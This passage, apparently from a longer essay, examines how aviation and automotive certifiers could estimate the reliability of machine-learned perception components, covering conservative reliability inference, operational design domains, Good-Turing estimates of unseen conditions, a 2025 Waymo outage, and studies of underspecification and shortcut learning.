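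Few people would board the airplane on that basis alone, since the remaining 10 percent could include software that fails on one flight in a hundred. But test flights would probably have exposed faulty software that failed often, and faulty software that almost never failed would do little harm. The worst case is in between, and Strigini and Povyakalo showed how to find it without guessing how unreliable faulty software is likely to be. If c is 90 percent and a fleet has flown for a year without failure, the chance of another failure-free year for the same fleet is above 95 percent. If the fleet flies ten times as much in the second year, their formula still gives about 93 percent.

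A thousand test flights can therefore support the first ten thousand or so flights in service, and those can support the next, larger batch. Rushby and colleagues call this bootstrapping and contend that it is the first scientific explanation of how aircraft software certification works, since nobody has to justify the fleet's whole service life at the start.

The weak point is c. A maker might argue from earlier products of the same process that never failed, or from the share of faults that its checks usually catch, but nobody can be sure that the earlier products had no faults or that the new one resembles them. Rushby and colleagues proposed asking certifiers how many of 100 systems that had met a given group of objectives would ever fail because of flawed low-level requirements. The answers would at least provide a number, though one based on opinion.

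Rushby also tried to estimate the chance that certified software is imperfect by working backwards from experience. If certification gives no credit for testing, it must assume that any imperfect software will fail. A failure rate of one in a billion then requires the chance of imperfection to be about one in a billion too, which Rushby doubts. Several incidents involved software that had flown far less than a billion hours, so the real failure rate of recent software might be one in ten million per hour or worse. If tests of the complete airplane show that imperfect software fails less than once in a thousand, level A may reduce the chance of imperfection only to about 1 in 10,000. That would still be excellent, and the estimate may be generous, since Daniels calls level A software "far from defect-free".

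Nuclear regulators, by contrast, assume that protection software is imperfect and require random testing to show that it fails on fewer than a set fraction of demands, typically 1 in 1,000.

### When measuring is practical

The nuclear example suggests that aviation may have given up on measurement too readily. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) argues that engineers can sometimes measure software reliability and lose something when they don't. In one of the paper's examples, a program and a mechanical part back each other up, and a third part fails with probability 1 in 100,000. Engineers who enter an unrealistically low failure rate for the program, as some do, will conclude that the third part is the main risk. But if they can justify only 1 in 100 for the program, and the mechanical part has the same failure probability, the pair fails with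 probability 1 in 10,000 and needs attention first.

Some programs are small enough to test completely. Ashmore's team tested a control algorithm that was already in service, running 320 test cases per second on each processor core. At that speed, a 32-core computer can try every combination of three 8-bit numbers and three yes-or-no flags, about 134 million cases, in under a day. For safety software that acts only in certain situations, testing all the inputs that should trigger it may be enough.

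Ashmore does not expect this to work for every program. Tests of real-time software are counted in hours of running, so the method would take millions of hours instead of millions of quick tests. It also requires an automatic way to determine the right answer in each case, and it cannot reveal that the requirements were wrong. All three limits apply to a landing aid that works from camera images.

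### The argument applied to a learned component

The makers of a landing aid know that it misreads some images. If any of those misreadings is dangerous, c, the probability of fault-freeness, is zero and the formula no longer gives a guaranteed minimum. If the aid fails dangerously once in a million approaches, it has a 99 percent chance of completing 10,000 approaches without such a failure, but only a 37 percent chance of completing a million. The Airbus A320 family had made 62 million flights by 2014, enough for about 62 dangerous failures at that rate. Salako and Muhammad prove a general result for conservative inference. As the period of future operation grows, the guaranteed chance of completing it without failure levels off at the probability of fault-freeness if no failure has been observed, but falls towards zero if even one has.

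The maker could legitimately argue that only dangerous faults count and that the rest of the system catches every serious misreading, but would then have to claim that whatever catches them is perfect. For complicated conventional software, Rushby recommends using a simple monitor, which might well be perfect, to check a complex program that surely isn't. A monitor would help the landing aid only if simple code could tell that a runway position was dangerously wrong without having to find the runway itself.

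Requirements for neural networks are also awkward. In *ML meets aerospace*, Luettig, Akhiat and Daw consider a requirement that a network recognise an object with 98 percent probability. A network that meets it can be wrong in the other 2 percent of cases without violating any requirement. A conventional program can have a tolerance too, but its engineers can usually state where the error lies and how large it can be.

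For a learned component, the chain of increasingly detailed specifications ends at that requirement. *AFE 87* (Redman, Ward and Carrico, 2020), the report of a project whose members included Airbus, Boeing, the FAA and NASA, notes that existing assurance processes depend on explicitly specified behaviour. A network's weights can be traced only to data, not to a requirement. A reviewer can check that the data include wet runways, but not what the network learned from those images. This matters more because requirements are already the weak point of conventional aviation software. DO-178C is very good at catching coding errors, which are a minor worry in a learned component, but less good at catching missing requirements, which in a learned component are any conditions left out of the data.

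Structural coverage is almost meaningless for a neural network. The code that runs the network mostly multiplies and adds, in the same order for every image. A single image can exercise nearly every line, so a maker could report full coverage after one test without knowing how the network handles any other image. Researchers have tried counting the neurons a test activates instead of the lines it runs, but Luettig and colleagues report that this does not cover behaviour in the same way. MC/DC also loses its other uses, because the branches in the code no longer correspond to distinctions in the requirements.

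### What the standards bodies found missing

In 2021, two standards bodies, SAE International in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe, published a joint review as SAE's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* and EUROCAE's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Safety-Related Systems Statement of concerns*. AIN (2021), an aviation news outlet, reported that the committees aimed to review all existing standards and identify the gaps. The review compared the standards for software, hardware and whole systems with the way engineers typically develop learned components. Warwick reported in *Standards Developers Identify Concerns, Next Steps For Certifying AI* that the review found the existing standards inadequate for certifying AI in safety-critical systems and concluded that the industry would have to develop new means of compliance.

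Among the missing pieces were a counterpart to traceability from requirements to design and a usable measure of test coverage. Luettig and colleagues went through the same standards in 2024 and found gaps beyond the software itself:

- Safety assessment has no accepted method for calculating a learned component's reliability and entering it in a fault tree.
- Designers of redundant systems use different processors, compilers or programming languages so that two channels won't fail together. Nobody has shown how different two networks' training data and structure must be to achieve the same.
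- The rules for software tools cover those that could insert an error or fail to detect one. A tool that stores and manages training data fits neither description well, though a mistake in it could spoil the component.
- Any software change after approval triggers a new certification, while makers of learned components expect to retrain them regularly.

They also say that aviation standards record practices that have worked in flight, but learned components cannot fly until there is a standard for approving them. DO-178C, by contrast, could draw on three decades of experience with airborne software.

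### Small networks with a full specification

The reasoning used to certify ordinary software still applies to some learned components. The easiest case is machine learning used as a design aid. Redman and colleagues give the example of an algorithm that tunes the feedback settings of a flight controller. Once engineers have fixed the settings, they can verify the controller in the usual way, regardless of how the settings were chosen. A small network that replaces a lookup table is nearly as easy to verify, because the table gives the right answer for every entry, and a maker can check the network exhaustively if it has few enough inputs.

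Luettig and colleagues tried a harder case, a small network that identifies the colour of an LED lamp from its current and voltage. They considered it for cabin lighting at level D and emergency lighting at level A, with a target of no more than about one error in a million. The task is very simple, and physics determines which factors affect the measurements. Much of the conventional argument still applied, including requirements for the data, tests on the real hardware and limits on memory and running time.

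However, they could not show that their list of operating conditions was complete, and they had no measure of whether the test data were sufficient. The measurements alone were not enough to identify a device that was not an LED. When they varied the temperature, the network misclassified some yellow LEDs at the hot end of the range.

The small-network reply is sound within limits, but even on that reply, the old logic still depends on a specification that exists independently of the training data. When engineers have such a specification, training saves them memory, computing time or tedious tuning. They turned to training for finding a runway in a camera image because they have no such specification for that task.

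## Can anyone estimate how often conditions will depart from the design?

The figure of 1 in 1,000 approaches falling outside the design, in the invented example of the landing aid, was a guess. A maker can do much better than guess for some departures, such as fog, which has been recorded for decades. There are hardly any records of fog with low sun over a half-repainted runway, and there are none for a condition that nobody has thought of.

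### Conditions with a record

Airports report visibility about once an hour, so ten years of reports from one airport give roughly 87,600 readings. Suppose that 4 percent of the readings between five and nine in the morning show fog too thick for the aid, and 0.6 percent of the readings at other times. Fog then fills about 1.2 percent of all hours. But the aid meets fog only when an airplane is landing, so the maker has to weight the weather by the timetable:

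P(fog on an approach) = sum over times of day of (share of approaches at that time) × (share of readings with fog at that time)

If 30 percent of approaches happen in those four morning hours, the result is 0.30 × 4% + 0.70 × 0.6%, or about 1.6 percent. Diversions and cancellations would lower it a little. Because fog lasts for hours, the thousand or so foggy readings might come from only 250 separate mornings, which would make the random error closer to 6 percent than 3, though that is still excellent for an estimate in this subject.

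Low sun is easier to estimate in one respect, because the sun's position can be calculated for every minute of the year. The maker counts the minutes when the sun is just above the far end of the runway and multiplies by the fraction of that time when the sky is clear. Icing is harder to estimate because pilots avoid the worst of it, so flight records undercount it. This may be one reason the FAA has no accepted figure for how often icing exceeds an airplane's approved limits.

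Road engineers do something similar with traffic recordings. They usually call a rare or extreme situation an *edge case*, and the survey *Edge Case Detection in Automated Driving* (2024) describes several ways to calculate where edge cases begin. Nakamura and colleagues fitted a curve to each measured quantity in manoeuvres such as another car cutting in, and used the range that holds 99 percent of cases to define what is "reasonably foreseeable", a phrase from the United Nations regulation on automated lane-keeping. De Gelder and Op den Camp instead used extreme value theory, which fits a separate curve to only the largest values, so that engineers can extrapolate to braking somewhat harder than any in the recordings.

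If each of ten independent quantities has a range that covers 99 percent of cases, nearly 10 percent of situations will still fall outside at least one range. Extrapolation also works only along a scale that somebody has already chosen to measure, so nobody could learn from better data on how hard cars brake that a mattress might fall off one.

### Combinations of conditions

Suppose the maker describes each approach by ten factors, such as light, visibility and surface, and gives each factor four levels. That makes 4^10 combinations, a little over a million, so a log of 100,000 approaches must leave more than 90 percent of them empty. For any one empty combination, the zero-failure rule gives an upper limit of only about 3 in 100,000. But the limits for all 950,000 or so empty combinations add up to about 28. Since a probability cannot exceed 1, the sum puts no useful limit on the chance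 that an approach will fall in one of them.

Engineers can estimate how often conditions occur together, without counting the combinations, by multiplying the conditions' separate frequencies, but this works only if the conditions are independent. Fog and low sun are both common just after dawn, so multiplying their frequencies would make the pair look much rarer than it is. Statistical models called copulas can represent such dependence, but they need data on the conditions occurring together, which are scarce.

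Testers therefore often settle for covering a few factors at a time. Sahu and Carlan (2024), in *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components*, use a measure called k-projection coverage, which checks whether the test data contain the combinations of any k factors. The example above has only 720 combinations of two factors and 7,680 of three, so a maker could cover most of them. Testers can also use the measure to suggest what data to collect next. One suggestion in the paper is sunny weather with snow and a rainbow, and Sahu and Carlan point out that someone must then judge whether this ever happens. Coverage doesn't measure how often a combination occurs in use.

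Some difficult combinations consist entirely of ordinary things. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Philip Koopman, who has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years, gives the example of a person with one hand on the pole of a stop sign. If the pole is fixed in the ground, the car should stop, let the person cross and then go. If the person is a road worker holding the pole, the car should wait until the worker turns the sign round. Every training set includes pedestrians, poles and stop signs, but a table of factors would probably have no column for whether the pole is fixed in the ground.

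### Kinds that nobody has seen

There is a way to estimate the total probability of everything missing from a log without knowing what is missing. Alan Turing devised it, and I. J. Good, a wartime colleague, published it in 1953. The Good-Turing estimate is

P(the next observation is of an unseen kind) ≈ N₁ / n

where n is the number of observations and N₁ is the number of kinds seen exactly once.

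To see why the estimate works, suppose that any one observation in the log had arrived last. It would have been a surprise only if its kind appears once in the log. That is true of N₁ of the n observations, so the next observation should be a surprise with probability of about N₁/n. More formally, a kind with probability p stays unseen through n observations with probability (1 − p)^n, so the expected total probability of all unseen kinds is the sum of p(1 − p)^n over all kinds. The expected value of N₁/n is the sum of p(1 − p)^(n−1), which is almost the same, so we can estimate the probability of a surprise without knowing how many kinds exist or how likely each one is.

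Suppose a maker has logged 100,000 hours of operation, and 40 kinds of unusual condition appear exactly once. The estimate is 40/100,000, or 4 in 10,000 per hour, so the component should encounter a new kind of condition about every 2,500 hours. The standard error also depends on how many kinds appear exactly twice. If 15 do, it is about √(40 + 2 × 15)/100,000, and the maker can say with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below about 5.4 in 10,000 per hour.

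This limits how often new kinds of condition can be expected, but the certifier also needs to know how often the component would fail dangerously when it met one. If it failed on every new kind, it would fail up to 5.4 times in 10,000 hours from this cause, thousands of times the limit for a hazardous failure. If it coped with all of them, it would never fail from this cause, and the count can't show where between those extremes the component lies. Most of the 40 kinds may have been harmless, like a hot-air balloon on the horizon, and the unseen kinds need not resemble them. The method also saves little testing when the limit is strict. If even one kind has been seen exactly once, the log must cover ten million hours for N₁/n to reach one in ten million.

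The estimate also depends on what counts as a kind. If the people who label the log put every animal on a runway into one category, a hundred sightings add nothing to N₁. If they label each species separately and only one of the animals was a cow, the cow adds one. Treating every camera image as its own kind makes N₁ equal to n, so the estimated probability that the next image will be new is 1, while putting all the images into one kind makes it zero. A useful definition would group conditions that the component handles alike, but a network may treat a brown dog and a white dog on snow quite differently, and the maker can find that out only by testing both.

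*Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2023) raises the same difficulty about rare cases generally. A case can be a whole driving situation or a change in a small patch of pixels, and nobody could list all the possible pixel changes. Not every rare case is difficult for the component. Yet the car standard ISO 21448 requires the maker to determine how much such cases add to the remaining risk. The practical course for a certifier is to fix the definition of a kind of case before anyone looks at the log, and to ask for additional estimates using broader and narrower definitions. If the estimates differ a hundredfold, they depend too heavily on the definition to be of much use.

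### Many rare surprises

Koopman (2018), in *Software Risk and Autonomy*, uses two imaginary worlds to answer a maker who might argue that each missing kind is too rare to matter much. In both, a self-driving car meets an unsafe surprise once in a million miles, and its maker drives a billion test miles and fixes every problem that turns up. The table adds the number of kinds seen exactly once, which follows from Koopman's figures.

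| | Few kinds of surprise | Many kinds of surprise |
|---|---|---|
| Number of kinds | 100 | 100,000 |
| Miles between occurrences of each kind | 100 million | 100 billion |
| Surprises in a billion test miles | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Kinds seen | All 100 | About 1,000 |
| Kinds seen exactly once | Almost certainly none | About 990 |
| After all the fixes | Perhaps no surprises left | A surprise every 1.01 million miles |

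In the second world, a billion miles of testing and a thousand repairs improve the car by 1 percent. Each remaining kind of problem is rare enough to dismiss as a freak event, but together these problems cause nearly all of the risk.

Good-Turing can also help a certifier tell Koopman's two worlds apart before repairs start, if the certifier asks for the counts by kind. The two makers have had the same number of surprises and could file identical summary reports. But the second maker has seen about 990 kinds of surprise exactly once in a billion miles, from which Good-Turing correctly estimates one new kind about every million miles.

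We need data to know which world the roads resemble. Koopman's slide has a question mark after "heavy tail distribution", the term for a world with a great many rare kinds, and the blog post *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) says only that a process of driving, failing and fixing might not work under such a distribution. Koopman is firmer in the more recent essay, writing that companies have spent tens of billions of dollars and found too many edge cases to catch them all, but gives no counts. The essay also questions whether the fixes work, citing a *Wired* report from March 2026 on a school district that tried without success to help train Waymo's cars to stop for school buses. If fixes often fail, even the first world would be harder to make safe than it seems.

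### Specifying the operational design domain

Everything so far assumes that people know where the design conditions end. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) asks makers to define the parameters of a learned component's operational design domain (ODD), but *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) notes that EASA does not prescribe a method. The paper proposes tables in which the maker first describes how people will use the whole system and in what conditions, then works down to the learned component and lists each parameter with its range and distribution. An estimate of exposure would go in the distribution column.

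*Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, 2023) sorts the parameters into three groups: the environment, the aircraft's operation and the health of its equipment. Its example is a component that works during takeoff, at speeds up to Mach 0.4 and altitudes from 1,300 feet below sea level to 15,000 feet above it. If the maker has too little data from airports below sea level, the model gets a narrower domain than the component, starting at sea level. If heavy cargo aircraft turn out to exceed Mach 0.4 on takeoff, either the component is not intended for them or the specification was wrong.

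Their definition of novelty is narrower than the usual one and rather useful. Data are novel if they lie within every range listed in the operational design domain (ODD) but would fall outside it if it included one more parameter. For example, if the ODD covers light, visibility and runway width but not the state of the markings, an approach in clear daylight to a half-repainted runway is novel. Nobody can assign a frequency to values of a parameter that the ODD omits.

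Experts write most ODDs early in development, when they know least about such omissions. In *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, a paper from the German Aerospace Center, Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026) instead derive the ODD from recorded conditions. They object to expert tables mainly because it is hard to specify how parameters interact. For example, an expert can easily write down the range of landing speeds, but would find it harder to write down how that range changes with weather and visibility.

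Their method treats each recorded condition as an anchor point and surrounds it with a bell-shaped function, worth 1 at the point itself and falling towards 0 with distance. For a new condition x, the contributions αᵢ of all the anchors combine into one score:

α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁) × (1 − α₂) × … × (1 − α_N)

If three anchors contribute 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 and the rest contribute nothing, the score is 1 − 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.73. The condition is inside the ODD if its score reaches a threshold. The maker decides what share of genuine conditions the threshold may wrongly exclude, then sets it using the scores of held-back recordings. If the maker also has examples that must be outside the ODD, the algorithm shrinks the functions that contribute most to their scores until every example is safely excluded.

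The resulting region can have gaps and curved edges. A simpler method that draws the tightest convex boundary around the data would include everything between a cluster of dry summer days and a cluster of snowy winter ones, such as slushy days, even with no recordings of slush. Christensen and colleagues tested their method on synthetic problems and an aviation case, and proved that, under stated assumptions, the region converges in volume on the true one as data accumulate.

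The method is less useful for estimating exposure than it might seem. It merges near-duplicate recordings before drawing the region, and although it keeps the number of visits to each condition as evidence, those numbers don't affect the region's shape. A condition seen ten thousand times and one seen once both count as inside. A threshold with a 1 percent allowance does imply that about 1 percent of future conditions should fall outside, but only if the future resembles the recordings. The space still has only the dimensions someone chose to record, so the method can't detect the half-repainted runway.

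### Judging whether the data are complete and representative

Somebody has to compare the training and test data with the ODD once it exists. EASA defines a data set as complete if it sufficiently covers the whole ODD, and as representative if its key characteristics are distributed similarly to those of the real inputs. A data set with one photograph from every kind of weather might be complete, but it would be far from representative because some kinds of weather are much more common than others.

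EASA commissioned a two-year project called MLEAP to find out how a maker could demonstrate either property. Airbus Protect, the French national testing laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis carried it out. EASA's *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024) is the final report. The team drew on more than 80 references and identified over fifteen factors that affect the two properties. It then tried the most promising methods on toy data, larger public data sets and finally aviation tasks, including detecting damage in photographs of aircraft and avoiding collisions between drones.

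The report dismissed few of the methods, but none measured completeness or representativeness directly. Most measure a more general quantity, such as how similar the samples are to one another, and an expert has to interpret the result. The report calls the information they provide "fuzzy". Methods for recorded speech gave no helpful results. The problem is circular, as the team acknowledges. An objective measurement would require knowing the full extent and distribution of the real conditions, and people collect data because they don't know those things.

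The two properties also conflict. If fog occurs on 1.6 percent of approaches, a representative training set contains so little fog that the network may not learn to handle it well. Makers therefore add extra fog, which makes the set less representative. This is harmless if the test data keep the natural frequencies or the maker can correct for the difference. Makers can make that correction for fog, but not for most of the other rare conditions they add to training sets.

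### Defining the domain by how to sample from it

*Safe and Certifiable AI Systems* (Schweighofer, Brune and colleagues, 2025), from the testing and certification company TÜV Austria and the Johannes Kepler University in Linz, proposes a way to avoid this circularity. It argues that a test result is meaningful only if the maker both describes the conditions and states a procedure by which an outsider could draw independent samples from the domain. The definition of the domain therefore covers how the inputs arise in practice, the technical requirements for recording them, and the sampling procedure. A test set is then representative if someone drew it at random by that procedure, so nobody has to compare it with an unknown distribution.

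Their example is a system that looks for scratches on metal parts, of which 80 percent are blue and 20 percent red. In a simple random sample, the system can score 80 percent by judging every blue part correctly and every red part wrongly. If the sample instead has equal numbers of each colour, a score of 80 percent means the system judged at least 60 percent of the red parts correctly. Both sampling procedures are valid, but a buyer can't learn much from a score without knowing which one was used.

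Ordinary statistics apply when the samples are random. If the requirement is 90 percent accuracy, 94 correct answers out of 100 are not enough to show that a system meets it, because a system with exactly 90 percent accuracy would do at least that well about 12 percent of the time. If the system gets 188 out of 200 right, which is the same score on a larger sample, that chance falls to 3 percent, low enough for the system to pass. A forerunner, *Functional trustworthiness of AI systems by statistically valid testing* (2023), described the resulting certificate as the only commercial one at the time that covered the quality of the finished system as well as its development.

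The approach suits a factory, where the parts already exist and an inspector can take any of them off the line. It could also work to some extent in open environments. Airlines could carry the landing aid's camera on ordinary flights, without showing its output to the pilots, and the maker could draw approaches at random from the recordings. The sample would include unusual cases, such as the half-repainted runway, about as often as they occur, and the maker wouldn't need to define kinds of conditions.

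Three obstacles remain. First, random sampling makes the statistics valid but doesn't reduce the number of samples needed, so a limit of one in ten million still requires about 30 million independent approaches. Second, nobody can sample next year's approaches, or those at an airport the airline doesn't yet serve. Schweighofer and colleagues saw a milder form of this problem in their audits, where makers tested a system on data from Germany, Austria and Switzerland but intended to sell it across Europe. Third, as they concede, people will interpret the definition of the domain differently. They propose to settle disputes by asking what an "average informed user" would understand, a standard borrowed from product liability law. That standard may be adequate for scratches on metal, but it seems a weak basis for deciding whether the domain includes volcanic haze.

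The third obstacle, raised by Koopman, is that inputs can be rare individually but not in total. Schweighofer and colleagues recognise that a system in an open world will meet inputs from outside its domain, which they define as those whose probability density is below some small threshold. They want the system to detect such inputs and handle them safely. But in the world with 100,000 kinds of surprise, every kind could fall below the threshold while the car still met a surprise every million miles.

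### When departures arrive together

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, nearly a third of the utility's customers there. Traffic lights went out across the city. Fortune (2025) described videos of Waymo's driverless taxis stopping at dead signals with their hazard lights flashing, some in the middle of intersections, so that other drivers had to swerve around them. Bloomberg's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) reported that cars had stopped mid-ride, and Waymo suspended the service.

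Waymo's cars already had a procedure for dark traffic lights. According to *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company's account of the day, they treat a dark light as a four-way stop and sometimes request confirmation before crossing. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, but so many cars requested confirmation at once that a backlog formed, and some waited long enough to add to the congestion. Waymo says the confirmation requests had worked in smaller outages and dated from its early deployment, when it had fewer cars. After that Saturday, the company began giving the whole fleet information about regional outages so that cars would cross more decisively. Waymo does not report how many cars got stuck or for how long.

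An average rate can hide a surge in demand, as some invented figures show. Suppose that each of 1,000 cars normally meets a dark traffic signal once in 500 hours and requests help at one in five of them. The company then gets a request every two or three hours. During an eight-hour outage, each car meets a dark signal every ten minutes, and requests rise to 1,200 an hour. If each request takes a minute and five people are on duty, they can answer 300 an hour, so the queue grows by 900 every hour. Yet the average over the year, including the outage, is only one or two requests an hour, which one person could handle.

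The formula for harm per use has the same weakness, because it treats the fallback's failure probability as fixed. In San Francisco the fallback partly depended on people, and it got worse because so many cars needed it at once. Those 7,000 crossings took place in one city, on one day, under one software version, so a statistician should count them as far fewer than 7,000 independent trials. Good-Turing estimates have a similar problem, because a single storm can add hundreds of sightings of one condition to a log and make that condition look common.

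For shared causes, a certifier should ask how often events occur and how many vehicles each would affect, not for a rate per mile. The number of vehicles affected changes as the fleet grows, even if the roads and the software stay the same. Utilities keep records of outages, so the likelihood of this one could have been estimated. Koopman urges companies to plan staffing for such surges, and to prepare for hurricanes and earthquakes before experiencing one.

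A single cause can also affect many aircraft at once. If fog or smoke drifts over a busy airport, every airplane with the same landing aid may have to go around within the same half hour. The good record of go-arounds comes mostly from airplanes that made them one at a time, with airspace clear of traffic and a landing slot available when they returned.

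## How do learned components behave when conditions depart from the design?

The landing aid's risk also depends on how often it fails dangerously when conditions depart from its design and the monitor misses the departure. In the invented example this rate was 10 percent, and a tenfold error in it would change the total risk about as much as a tenfold error in the frequency of departures. Engineers can measure the rate only for conditions they can stage or collect data on, such as blur or dirt on the lens. In these measurements, performance drops sharply, and networks with the same score on ordinary tests can drop by very different amounts.

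### What goes wrong in training

A training algorithm usually minimises the average error over all its examples, so each condition counts in proportion to how often it appears. Suppose that 1.6 percent of the training images show fog. A certain adjustment to the network would lower the error rate in clear air by 0.1 percentage points and raise it in fog by 5 points. The average error would change by

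0.984 × (−0.1) + 0.016 × 5 ≈ −0.02 points

The algorithm keeps the adjustment because the average improves, even though the aid becomes much worse in fog. A large network can often fit both conditions, but minimising the average does not ensure that it will.

Training can also produce shortcuts, which are cues that accompany the right answer in the training data but not everywhere else. The classifier that took snow as evidence of a bear had learned one. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes a skin-diagnosis network that relied heavily on the surgical ink doctors had drawn around lesions they judged cancerous. The ink helped predict the diagnosis, so using it would improve the network's score on an ordinary test with similar photographs. But the ink would be missing in a clinic that runs the network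 before a doctor has examined the patient.

Networks never learn some useful features. The National Academies committee calls deep learning "lazy" because networks learn to represent only the aspects of an image that the training task requires. If every stop-sign pole in the training images is fixed in the ground, the network can do well without representing whether a pole is fixed. It would then represent Koopman's road worker holding a stop sign much like a pedestrian standing beside one, and training on another million images of fixed poles would not change this.

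Nor does a wrong answer necessarily come with low confidence. A classifier gives each class a score and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. With two classes, "runway" and "no runway", and scores a and b, the usual conversion is

P(runway) = e^a / (e^a + e^b)

Scores of 3 and 1 for two classes give the first a probability of 88 percent. If strange lighting doubled the strength of every feature that feeds the scores, they would become 6 and 2, and the probability would rise to 98 percent, even though the image was less like the training data. Makers can calibrate these probabilities so that answers given with 90 percent confidence are right 90 percent of the time, but they do so with data from familiar conditions.

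### Networks that differ only under stress

Shortcuts are harder to manage because networks trained on the same data often learn different ones, as D'Amour and colleagues showed in 2020. They call a training process underspecified when it can produce many networks that do equally well on ordinary tests but reach their answers in different ways.

A simple invented case shows how this happens. Suppose that the landing aid works out its distance from the centreline using two cues, the painted edges of the runway and the lights beside them. In every training image the two cues agree, so the formula

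estimate = w × (distance from paint) + (1 − w) × (distance from lights)

is exactly right whatever the value of w, and the value that training settles on may depend on the random numbers it started from. On a half-repainted runway, the paint might indicate a position 20 metres off while the lights are still correct. A network with w = 0.1 would then be wrong by 2 metres, and one with w = 0.9 by 18 metres. No number of ordinary approaches would reveal which of the two the maker had built.

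To test whether real networks behave this way, D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on the ImageNet benchmark. The copies differed only in their random seed, the number that determines the random choices made in training. The team also prepared 30 copies of a larger network, BiT, all starting from one version already trained on about 300 million images. They then tested every copy on ImageNet pictures with simulated damage at the benchmark's highest intensity, and on ObjectNet, a set of photographs of objects in varied settings and positions.

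| Test images | ResNet-50 error rate | Spread between copies | BiT error rate | Spread between copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 24.1% | 0.1 | 13.8% | 0.1 |
| Altered brightness | 39.3% | 0.3 | 27.7% | 0.2 |
| Pixelation | 80.3% | 2.4 | 44.5% | 0.8 |
| Motion blur | 90.0% | 0.7 | 48.5% | 0.8 |
| Altered contrast | 90.9% | 0.8 | 53.8% | 1.9 |
| ObjectNet | 74.1% | 0.2 | 48.0% | 0.5 |

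The spread is the standard deviation in percentage points. On ordinary images the copies of ResNet-50 scored almost the same, but on pixelated ones the spread was more than twenty times as large, and the best and worst of the 50 were probably about ten points apart. A maker who trained all 50 and submitted the one with the best score on ordinary images would in effect be choosing its resistance to pixelation at random. Retraining with the same data and settings would produce another random level of resistance.

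They found something similar in medicine, with a milder and more realistic departure. Ten copies of a network that looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina differed only in the random starting values for their final training. The copies' performance varied more on 287 images from a camera type absent from the training data than on the 3,712 ordinary test images, a difference too large to attribute to the smaller sample (p = 0.007). Two of the copies had nearly identical calibration on all four familiar camera types but clearly different calibration on the new one. A hospital that bought a new camera could therefore find that the network's stated confidence no longer corresponded to the same accuracy as before, while a second hospital using another copy might notice no change.

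Their evidence on skin conditions is weaker. Ten copies of another network varied in accuracy on one skin type more than chance would easily explain (p = 0.03). But the team tested four skin types, so the probability of getting at least one p-value that low by chance is more than one in ten, and they present the finding as exploratory.

### Large pretrained models

These experiments are six years old, and larger models trained on more data perform better on altered images. BiT made roughly half as many mistakes as ResNet-50 on blurred images. But BiT's copies still differed from one another, and they differed more than the copies of ResNet-50 did when the contrast was altered.

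Shortcuts also persist in larger models. *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports tests of LLaVA-1.6-7B, a model with about seven billion parameters that answers questions about pictures. The test images showed an object's usual surroundings without the object. The model wrongly reported the object in 61 percent of images that contained only the background, 65 percent of those from which the researchers had digitally removed the object, and 56 percent of those that contained only a related cue.

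LLaVA-1.6-7B is small by current standards, and the researchers built these images to provoke this mistake, so the rates would be much lower on everyday photographs. Still, it is the same mistake as seeing a bear in the snow. Further training to remove the associations brought the rates down to between 12 and 23 percent, a big improvement but still far too high for a safety requirement. The repair also works only on shortcuts that someone has already found in the model's behaviour. Context is often useful too, so a landing aid that ignored approach lights altogether might find fewer real runways in haze.

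The National Academies committee recommends looking for shortcuts with tests that replace the background or randomly alter details that should not matter, then check whether the answer changes. It also wants tools that identify which parts of an image determined the answer. Both would probably have exposed the snow and ink shortcuts, because an engineer looking at the results would recognise those cues as irrelevant. They would help less with a cue that no person can see or name.

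### Does a good ordinary score predict a good score in bad conditions?

When models are very different, accuracy on ordinary images predicts performance under stress to some extent. BiT beat ResNet-50 by ten points on ordinary images and also beat it on every stress test in the table. D'Amour and colleagues cite several studies from 2020 in which larger models and larger data sets improved results under stress roughly in line with ordinary accuracy. So a maker choosing between an old design and a much more accurate new one can reasonably expect the new one to do better in fog as well.

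It is hard to predict how much accuracy either design will lose. BiT's error rate rose by 14 points under altered brightness and by 40 under altered contrast, and a certifier could not have foreseen such different losses from its ordinary score.

Among copies of one design, the relation almost disappears. D'Amour and colleagues found no correlation distinguishable from zero between the copies' ordinary accuracy and their accuracy under any type of simulated damage, or between their accuracy under one type of damage and another. There may still be a weak correlation, because with 50 copies they could easily have missed one below about 0.3, and the copies hardly differed on ordinary images. On ObjectNet, they did find a moderate correlation of 0.47 for BiT. The sensible reading is that a ten-point gap in ordinary accuracy helps predict which component will do better in non-ideal conditions,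 but a gap of a tenth of a point doesn't. Candidates for certification have all passed the ordinary tests, so the gaps between them will usually be small.

The network that performs better overall is sometimes the more fragile one. In 2023, He and Schumann, in *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System*, compared two networks that use images from a wing-mounted camera to steer a drone along the middle of a runway. They tested the networks in a flight simulator, where each run took about three minutes. With a clean lens, both networks kept the aircraft close enough to the line, partly because the simple controller that used their outputs tolerated their errors. They then simulated a patch of dirt on the lens and moved it around the image.

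The first network performed very well overall but could not do the job at all when there was dirt in certain places. The second performed worse overall but was not very sensitive to dirt. The researchers had a monitor switch between the two instead of choosing one. Two networks in one simulator are a small sample, but a maker who chose between them by average performance alone would have kept the one that a single patch of mud in the wrong place could cause to fail.

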